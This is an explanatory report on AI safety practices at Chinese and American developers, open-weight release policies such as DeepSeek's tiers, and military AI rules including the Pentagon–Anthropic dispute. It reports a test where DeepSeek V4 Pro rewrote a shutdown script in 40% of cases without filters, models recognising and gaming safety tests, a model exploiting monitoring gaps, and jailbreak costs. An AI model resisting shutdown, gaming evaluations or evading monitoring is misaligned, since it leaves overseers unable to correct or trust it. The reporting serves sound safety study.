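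Concordia AI is based in Beijing and has reason to be tactful about Chinese companies, but it still ranked two American model families, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, as the safest. CAISI, which has the opposite incentive, used models from the same two companies as its reference and found them much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's. The two organisations are unlikely to share a bias, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's advantage is probably real. Concordia AI's results also show that an American developer can be among the worst, which CAISI's results do not cover.

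Concordia AI found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. One plausible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse known kinds of dangerous requests, but nobody has an equally simple way to make it honest about its own actions. In the 2025 results, only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, and 30% of models scored below 50.

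Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. In the first report, the highest indices had risen by 17% to 50% in a year. The newer increase suggests that safeguards haven't kept up with capability, but because it is tied to a threshold, the danger itself hasn't necessarily grown by the same amount.

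### Dangerous because capable, or because careless?

The models differ in capability, which affects every comparison here, and a risk index is one way to address this. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on a target, the most serious kind of exploit, in 41 tasks. The leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so this test can't show which models refuse more.

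If their safeguards fail, the American models are more dangerous because they are more capable. A weaker model with weak safeguards may therefore do less harm than a stronger model whose safeguards rarely fail, and refusal rates don't measure this difference.

Some accusations against Chinese AI are really about capability. *Red Lines* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assesses the national security risks of advanced Chinese systems. According to a Chinese translation, whose editors present the report as the work of American hawks, CNAS puts China 3 to 12 months behind the United States. It warns that Chinese models could support intelligence analysis and military planning, and that prices up to 17 times lower than those of American models are making foreign users dependent on them. It also reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of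 virology skills, above a human average of 22.6%.

Most of these concerns would remain even if Chinese developers were the most careful in the world, because an army can use a perfectly controllable model for planning, and a low price doesn't make a model unsafe. The virology score does matter for safety, but such capabilities aren't unique to Chinese models. Concordia AI found that four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at correcting biological protocols.

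CNAS's main proposal does concern safeguards. It would have the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release, covering weaknesses such as vulnerability to jailbreaking and hijacking. CAISI and its British partner needed seven days to assess Kimi K3, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release. Even the seven-day assessment based its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark. An assessment done in three days would provide a quick warning but probably wouldn't compare models fairly.

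### Grades for nine developers

Tests of a finished model reveal little about how its developer makes decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to assess this. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, graded nine companies in six areas using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall scores (4.0 is an A), grades in two of the six areas, and two facts about disclosure.

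| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Published safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | No | No |
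| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No | No |

The grades depend heavily on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' own reports as true. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A company could score badly on both and still test its models well. The institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes.

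Comparing the two graded areas gives a rough idea of how much disclosure affects the grades. Risk assessment covers the tests a company has run, which outsiders mostly know about only if the company publishes them. With the letter grades converted to points, the American companies average 1.8 in this area and the Chinese companies average 0. Current harms relies more on independent safety benchmarks and known incidents, and the American companies average 1.5 in it, compared with 1.4 for the Chinese companies.

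So the gap between the countries almost disappears where outsiders can observe the results. Some caution is needed because the current harms area also covers issues such as privacy, military use and chatbots' alleged role in suicides, and the American companies may face more lawsuits partly because they have more users. Results in this area are also weak evidence about risks from pathogens or loss of control.

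The index also omits Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model that the two governments' institutes had tested on hacking by July.

### Who publishes frameworks and test results

All five American companies in the index have published a safety framework, but none of the three Chinese companies has.

Differences in regulation may explain part of this, since California requires large developers to publish a framework and China doesn't. The index tells all three Chinese companies that deferring entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity" about the most extreme risks. The criticism is fair, because the tests chatbots must pass in China don't cover those risks.

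Mistral, the EU's leading developer, came last even though the EU has the most demanding law. That counts against the theory that strict governments produce careful companies. But the experts graded Mistral two months before the Commission could enforce that law on frontier models, so the next edition will be a better test.

A published framework is also weak evidence of care. xAI has one, but it names nobody with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold, and xAI scores below two Chinese companies that have none. The best frameworks have become weaker too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have softened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is understandable in a race, but it means that one careless company can make the others less cautious.

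Published safety test results are scarcer than safety frameworks. Z.ai published coding benchmark scores for GLM-5.2 but none for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Self-reported results also need checking. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it lagged by about eight months. Companies may likewise choose safety tests that make their models look good.

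The leading American companies publish far more, but they also leave gaps. None of the nine companies ran an experiment to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, for example by comparing novices with and without access to it. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time, which is late if the danger is a model acting against its developer from inside the company.

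### What the tests can miss

A model can behave differently in different languages. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but 7% in English. This test measured censorship rather than frontier safety, but it shows that testing in English can misrepresent how a model responds to Chinese users. Refusals of dangerous requests may also vary by language.

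Chinese and foreign evaluators also test for different things. CAICT has observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones give more weight to frontier risks and malicious intentions. A Chinese developer may therefore have done a lot of testing that isn't recognized abroad, though much of it wouldn't prevent severe harm.

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing to noticing nearly as often as American models within a few months. For most of the period covered here, this problem probably affected American results more than Chinese ones, so it may have made American models look somewhat safer by comparison.

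The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a related claim about China alone. A joint congressional report in November found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is possible, and a customer protecting a power grid has good reason to worry about a supplier under a rival government's authority. But the safety concern applies to any model that can recognise when it is being tested, not only to Chinese ones.

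### Company or country?

In the AI Safety Index, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about 1.0. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is twice as large. A rough analysis of variance attributes about 43% of the variation among the eight scores to country and 57% to differences between companies in the same country.

With only eight companies, those percentages could easily change. They also probably overstate how much the country matters, because the index weights disclosure heavily and the Chinese companies disclose little.

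Direct tests show that safeguards vary widely among American models. In July the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to get four of them to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each (FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). Google is third in the index, so a company with good documents doesn't always have strong safeguards.

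xAI does badly on nearly every measure. The index's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and they criticised the company over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. Meta is harder to place. It has a framework with good analysis of possible threats and pays outsiders who find catastrophic flaws, but its framework is weak on chemical and biological risks, and it has a poor record on children's safety and on staff who speak out.

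The Chinese companies also differ from one another. Z.ai answered the survey and did some safety research, and its GLM-5.2 model resisted attacks better than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models that CAISI tested alongside it.

A model's behaviour therefore seems to depend more on the company than on the country. The country has more effect on how much outsiders can find out, which makes it harder to decide whether to trust a Chinese model. But a government that banned Chinese models on safety grounds and bought Grok instead might be little safer. It would do better to require the same test results from every supplier.

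Such results also go out of date quickly. Between the last two editions of the index, about six months apart, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Chinese companies were also changing their practices by the autumn. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for hacking, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department.

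## Is releasing model weights openly a neglect of safety?

The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers publish theirs. This is the most visible difference between the two industries, and critics often treat it as proof that China's is careless. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its means of correcting a mistake. How reckless that is depends on what the model can do and whether the developer tested the version that others will run.

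### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses its filters and its ability to watch for patterns of misuse, close a customer's account or replace the model if someone finds a flaw.

A model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a middle way between open and closed release, warns that neither regulation nor safeguards can yet contain the resulting risks.

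### A shutdown test with and without filters

A November 2026 test of DeepSeek's open-weight flagship gave some idea of how much the filters matter. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and compares the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and its own predecessor. DeepSeek paid a price agreed in advance and had no say over the findings. Until then, mostly American companies had commissioned such outside audits, according to *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026).

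One test checked whether the model would interfere with a script meant to shut it down. The model rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without filters, compared with 12% with them.

These percentages are at best a rough guide. The model often identified the scenario as a test, so it might have behaved better than usual or treated the script as part of a puzzle. Concordia AI also tested the model through an API (a way to send it requests) and saw only its outputs, so the results don't show what someone could do by retraining the weights. The model showed little ability to copy itself or act covertly for long, so an operator could presumably still have shut it down.

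The results on misuse are more worrying for now. When attackers kept adapting their jailbreaks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, and with them on, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the test.

Another Chinese safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model in October. AsiaOne reports that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and followed deceptive instructions during long tasks.

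### The case for openness

Open weights make outside inspection easier. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai, whereas Britain's institute depends on developers' goodwill to examine closed models. But according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, few developers publish their training data and code along with the weights, so outsiders can study how a model behaves but usually not what it learned from.

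Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July, has argued that open models help with defence. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open model from China instead, Roytburg reports. People analysing an attack have to ask about malicious code, and a filter can't easily distinguish their questions from an attacker's.

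Hugging Face makes money from hosting open models, so Delangue has a financial interest in the lesson. Developers of closed models could also approve defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and keeping OpenAI's weights closed did not prevent this attack.

Delangue also argued that the bigger risk is a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI. His argument gained some support in June, when an American directive led Anthropic to take its two strongest models offline. No government could have taken a model offline if it was already on thousands of private servers. That reassures people who worry about concentrated power and alarms people who worry about dangerous models.

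Developers of closed models have an interest in this dispute too. Roytburg points out that OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed models, and that the extensive testing and verification they want from governments is easiest for a few well-funded companies to provide.

### The case for restriction

An open release can't be undone, so its developer has to find the dangers beforehand. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that these dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, which could also turn the public against openness altogether.

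Openness helps defenders more against some dangers than others. In hacking, a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find and repair flaws, although a hospital with two IT staff will be slower than a criminal gang. Openness helps defenders less in biology, because a model that helps a novice make a pathogen doesn't supply anyone with a vaccine. It therefore makes sense to judge a release separately for each kind of harm. *Beyond the Binary* proposes opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its developer can reduce the risks.

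### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek adopted a version of this approach on 3 December, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. In June, the AI Safety Index had found no published safety framework at the company. DeepSeek still promises to release open weights, but a model it approves for its website and API now needs separate approval before anyone can download it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

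The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice lists almost the same four, and the policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk", so European law may have influenced DeepSeek. The company also refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, adds that the company repeats the tests with its service's filters off if it plans to publish the weights. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover fine-tuning by hostile users, and a test that leaves this out will underestimate the danger.

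DeepSeek then puts the model into one of three tiers for each risk area:

| Tier | The model's capability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
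| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if a model fails, the company can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability.

DeepSeek's new ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, security, law and product, and can invite outside experts when necessary (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). DeepSeek also keeps the staff who evaluate models organisationally separate from those who release them, which is better than letting a product team evaluate its own models. But the committee consists mostly of insiders, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical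 limits. It hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether it made a decision carefully or for convenience. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that voluntary promises will always hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### One model, two tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model and rates its abilities from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

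| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 85 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 70 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 35 | L1 |

The model is L2 for cyberattacks, so DeepSeek can't release its weights under the standard procedure. It may put the model on its website, with filters, while staff work out how close the model comes to a red line. They might check whether it could break into a live company network without help. The committee then decides, and may give security firms the weights first.

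Now suppose that before the committee meets, a rival publishes an open model that scores 75 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek's model still scores 70, but it is now L1. The policy no longer requires the red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

There is a good argument for judging a model's release by how much risk it adds. If criminals can already download a model that scores 75, releasing one that scores 70 gives them little that is new. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek records both the effect of each release on its own and how much it adds to the total risk.

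Repeated releases can weaken these limits over time. Any developer in the world, including one with no safety policy, can raise the bar for L1, and nobody can lower it again because published weights stay public. Progress in closed models also loosens the rules. If the best closed model improves from 85 to 95 for cyberattacks, a DeepSeek model that scores 88 drops from L3 to L2 and no longer has to show a safety margin. Fast progress in America can therefore relax the limits on a company in China. Transformer had already criticised an earlier approach to open releases for relying on a "moving target".

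Closed developers can have similar clauses. One company's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) bases some of its protection for model weights on a comparison with open-weight models on the market. A single open release could therefore lead other companies to guard their models less carefully.

DeepSeek could fix much of this by applying its red lines in every tier. It could refuse, for instance, to publish any model that substantially helps a novice make a pathogen, whatever its rivals have released.

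The tiers are also based only on capability, not on how well a model behaves. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight models in every area, so it would probably be L1 throughout. The same model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of cases without filters. DeepSeek's standard assessment covers what a model tends to do, so it might still catch such a problem, but no committee would have to approve the release.

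### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. It launched the model on 14 August but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after missing the date it had announced.

By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting software flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, it scored 84.5, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it remained behind both at exploiting them. Under DeepSeek's later rules, a developer could argue for L3 on the first result and L2 on the second, so the level can depend on the choice of test.

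A Concordia AI researcher said that, as far as they knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify a delayed release of weights on safety grounds (ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training necessarily carries over to anyone who downloads the weights.

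Z.ai spent the two-week delay on extra safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence also requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to complete a security review if they want to offer the model as a service. The delay shows that a Chinese developer will hold back weights temporarily at some commercial cost, but it is still unknown whether Z.ai would ever withhold them permanently.

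### What governments allow

China's government could stop these releases but has mostly allowed them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials also have reasons to favor open models, which put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may improve foreigners' opinion of China. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 warns about open weights, but its advice is voluntary.

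In October 2026 China introduced new export controls on AI. Concordia AI described them as "not the end of open weight", and events since then support that reading. DeepSeek recommitted to open release in December, and Alibaba published another open Qwen model around the same time, according to a headline on TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Stanford HAI had warned in December 2025 that China's support for open models was not guaranteed to continue. If Beijing does restrict them, it may do so to keep valuable technology at home, and the restriction would then be little evidence of concern for safety.

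American federal policy also favours openness. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to build open models, partly so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones. In August 2026 White House officials exempted open-weight models from their voluntary tests for now. So neither the Chinese nor the American government requires a developer to check whether a model can help make weapons before publishing the weights.

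The EU does require such checks for models with systemic risk, because the AI Act's open-source exemptions don't cover them. But its power to order a recall is much less effective once people have downloaded the weights.

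## Do military and secret state programmes follow safety rules?

Armed forces and intelligence agencies mostly set their own safety rules, and outsiders can rarely check whether they follow them. Civilian AI laws do not cover most of their work. Possible neglect is therefore most worrying in these programmes, because a careless army could do great harm and few outsiders would see the warning signs.

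### What the civilian laws leave out

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a company runs them. The main reasons given in *Recital 24* are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law already governs warfare.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A developer that sells one model to both banks and an army still has its ordinary duties for that model, but a model it trains only for the army would be exempt.

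Other EU law still applies to some of the systems excluded from the AI Act. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, points out that data protection law can cover them if they process personal data. But a privacy regulator wouldn't check whether soldiers can shut a system down. Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* says EU courts can also review national security measures that put duties on private companies.

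China's Interim Measures have no military clause, but they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a military command system also falls outside them. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before using it, but exempted national security systems. These include weapons systems and those used for intelligence, code-breaking and commanding forces. The Biden administration had written a separate framework for such systems in October 2024, which prohibited some uses, including removing people from decisions on nuclear weapons. In January 2025, Trump ordered a review of policies that stemmed from Biden's AI order.

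Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. For example, a published safety report on a weapon could show an enemy how to defeat it. But inspectors with security clearance could still read the report if it were kept secret.

### The rules that armed forces write for themselves

| | Main documents | On human control | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (revised 2023) | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Senior Pentagon officials |
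| Britain | Defence AI policy (2022) and a directive on dependable AI (2024) | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select targets | The Ministry of Defence |
| NATO | Principles of responsible use (2021) | People can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | Each member state |
| China | Position paper (2021) and arms control white paper (2025) | Weapons stay under human control | Unknown |

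The American directive has the most detailed known procedure. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons twice, before development begins and again before troops receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions and that commanders can limit where and how long it operates. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

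The directive doesn't ban weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. It also excludes cyber operations, although hacking is where frontier models caused most of the trouble in 2026. An AI agent that attacks an enemy's power grid would therefore not need the review that an armed drone might.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for testing. The strategy treats "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. It didn't repeal the directive, but the 30-day target gives officials a strong incentive to keep their checks short.

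China's November 2025 white paper calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" military AI, along with quality control and ways to respond to risks. Concordia AI notes that the paper also reaffirms a commitment to avoid an AI arms race and warns about AI and dual-use chemicals. The paper's section on nuclear weapons doesn't mention risks from AI.

In a 2022 paper for a UN meeting, China said states should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, act without any human intervention, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn to exceed what people expect of them. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. Under this definition, a drone with an off switch would probably not count as unacceptable, even if it chose its own targets. China has published nothing like the American review procedure, so it isn't known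 who in its armed forces can reject an unsafe system.

All these texts are fairly general, and governments wrote most of them before agents built on frontier models existed. None sets a public test for whether a model deceives its operators or resists shutdown.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed more about military AI rules than most official documents do. Anthropic had signed the $200 million contract in July 2025. The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

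Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, describes how the dispute escalated:

1. In January, Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".
2. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term.
3. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
4. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier.
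5. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that an elected government should decide how to fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by the radio station WFMD that military control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, argues that troops can't rely on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon also said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

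Anthropic said that frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that AI made mass surveillance possible in ways the law didn't yet address. In court it argued that the label was retaliation for its views. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while treating it as a danger. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

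The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached different results. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled against one designation (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November.

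Both sides cited the unpredictability of AI. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep models out of autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that it also helped to justify excluding Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that suppliers shouldn't make military decisions, since a company answers to its shareholders and a commander whose base is under attack can't wait for a supplier's lawyers. But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another company. Instead it used a rarely invoked security law, which showed other suppliers that they could lose their defence business if they insisted on a limit.

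"Lawful" is a weak standard here because no American law specifically bans fully autonomous weapons. The main limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI announced its own agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal. It said the contract ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, but it tied those limits largely to existing law and policy.

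The dispute shows that the Pentagon won't accept safety limits from a supplier, so its own rules and their enforcement matter more. It doesn't prove that the department is reckless with AI.

### DeepSeek in Chinese military tenders

The evidence on China comes mostly from procurement notices, patents and research papers. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from the People's Liberation Army that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A few months earlier an American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the army and the defence industry, but Reuters couldn't verify the count. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, has shown a military vehicle that it says uses DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions.

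These records strongly suggest that the Chinese military, like the American military, wants to use commercial models. They are poor evidence that it neglects safety, because a tender shows only what a unit hoped to buy, not whether the unit received a working system or how it tested one. Reuters couldn't confirm that all the products existed.

Because DeepSeek's models have open weights, the company couldn't enforce limits like Anthropic's on the Chinese military. Concordia AI's shutdown test suggests that an army connecting such a model to real equipment would need strong controls of its own. It isn't known whether the Chinese army has such controls. No Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused a military use, and one that did would be taking a much greater risk than Anthropic.

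### Who has promised human control?

Governments have made several promises to keep people in charge of military AI. None of those in the table is legally binding.

| Date | Agreement | What it covers | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | Responsible military use in general | Russia, which wasn't invited |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Includes human control over nuclear weapons | China |
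| November 2024 | Biden and Xi's statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | All other nuclear powers |
| February 2026 | Principles, A Coruña | Responsible military use in general | The United States and China |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi's understanding | Military decisions, in unclear terms | All other states |

China signed the text from the first summit but not the one from the second, in Seoul, where nearly 100 countries took part (AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024)). At the third summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed.

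Two months after China declined the Seoul text, Xi agreed with Biden on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words (Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024)). China's official summary made the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. So China probably wasn't objecting to human control itself when it declined the Seoul text. The promise also required little change from either country, since neither seemed about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, as The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) notes.

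The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't mention the information a leader relies on to make it. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but the machine's mistake could determine it. The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in 2022, promising human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear weapons.

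The understanding of November 2026 is vaguer still. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, covers a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave after the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a general could launch an operation and let AI choose every target.

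Neither version appears in any published text. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Even "involved" could mean very little, since an officer who has five seconds to approve each of several hundred targets is involved but can hardly judge any of them.

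In the same week, states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to negotiate it within a year. The conference in Geneva instead told states to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

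That account, which relays the Guardian, mainly blames Russian objections. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also name the United States. So the American government was helping to keep a promise of human control from becoming law in the same week that one of its ministers praised such a promise.

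### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A binding treaty wouldn't have guaranteed compliance either. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in 1972. The convention bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines.

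In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found the explanation plausible for years. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

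Some of the people involved believed the United States was cheating too, although it had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. An exaggerated fear of a rival helped justify taking risks, as it had in the race for the atomic bomb.

Just as a vaccine plant could hide weapons work, a data centre that serves chatbots can also run a military model. In both cases, a state's signature on a treaty reveals little without inspections. Sverdlovsk also weakens the idea that a state will be careful because an accident would hurt its own people.

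The comparison with the Soviet biological weapons programme fails in other respects. The Soviet Union broke a clear ban, but no treaty bans military AI, so a state can do most of what its critics fear without violating one. Training a frontier model also takes a huge number of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city, which is harder to hide than a row of fermenters and so makes verification easier. This advantage disappears once a model exists, because a military unit can adapt downloaded weights on a modest number of servers that satellites would not detect.

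Soviet specialists worked in closed institutes, but most people who can build frontier models work for companies, change jobs and talk to journalists. That makes a large secret project harder to staff, at least in the United States.

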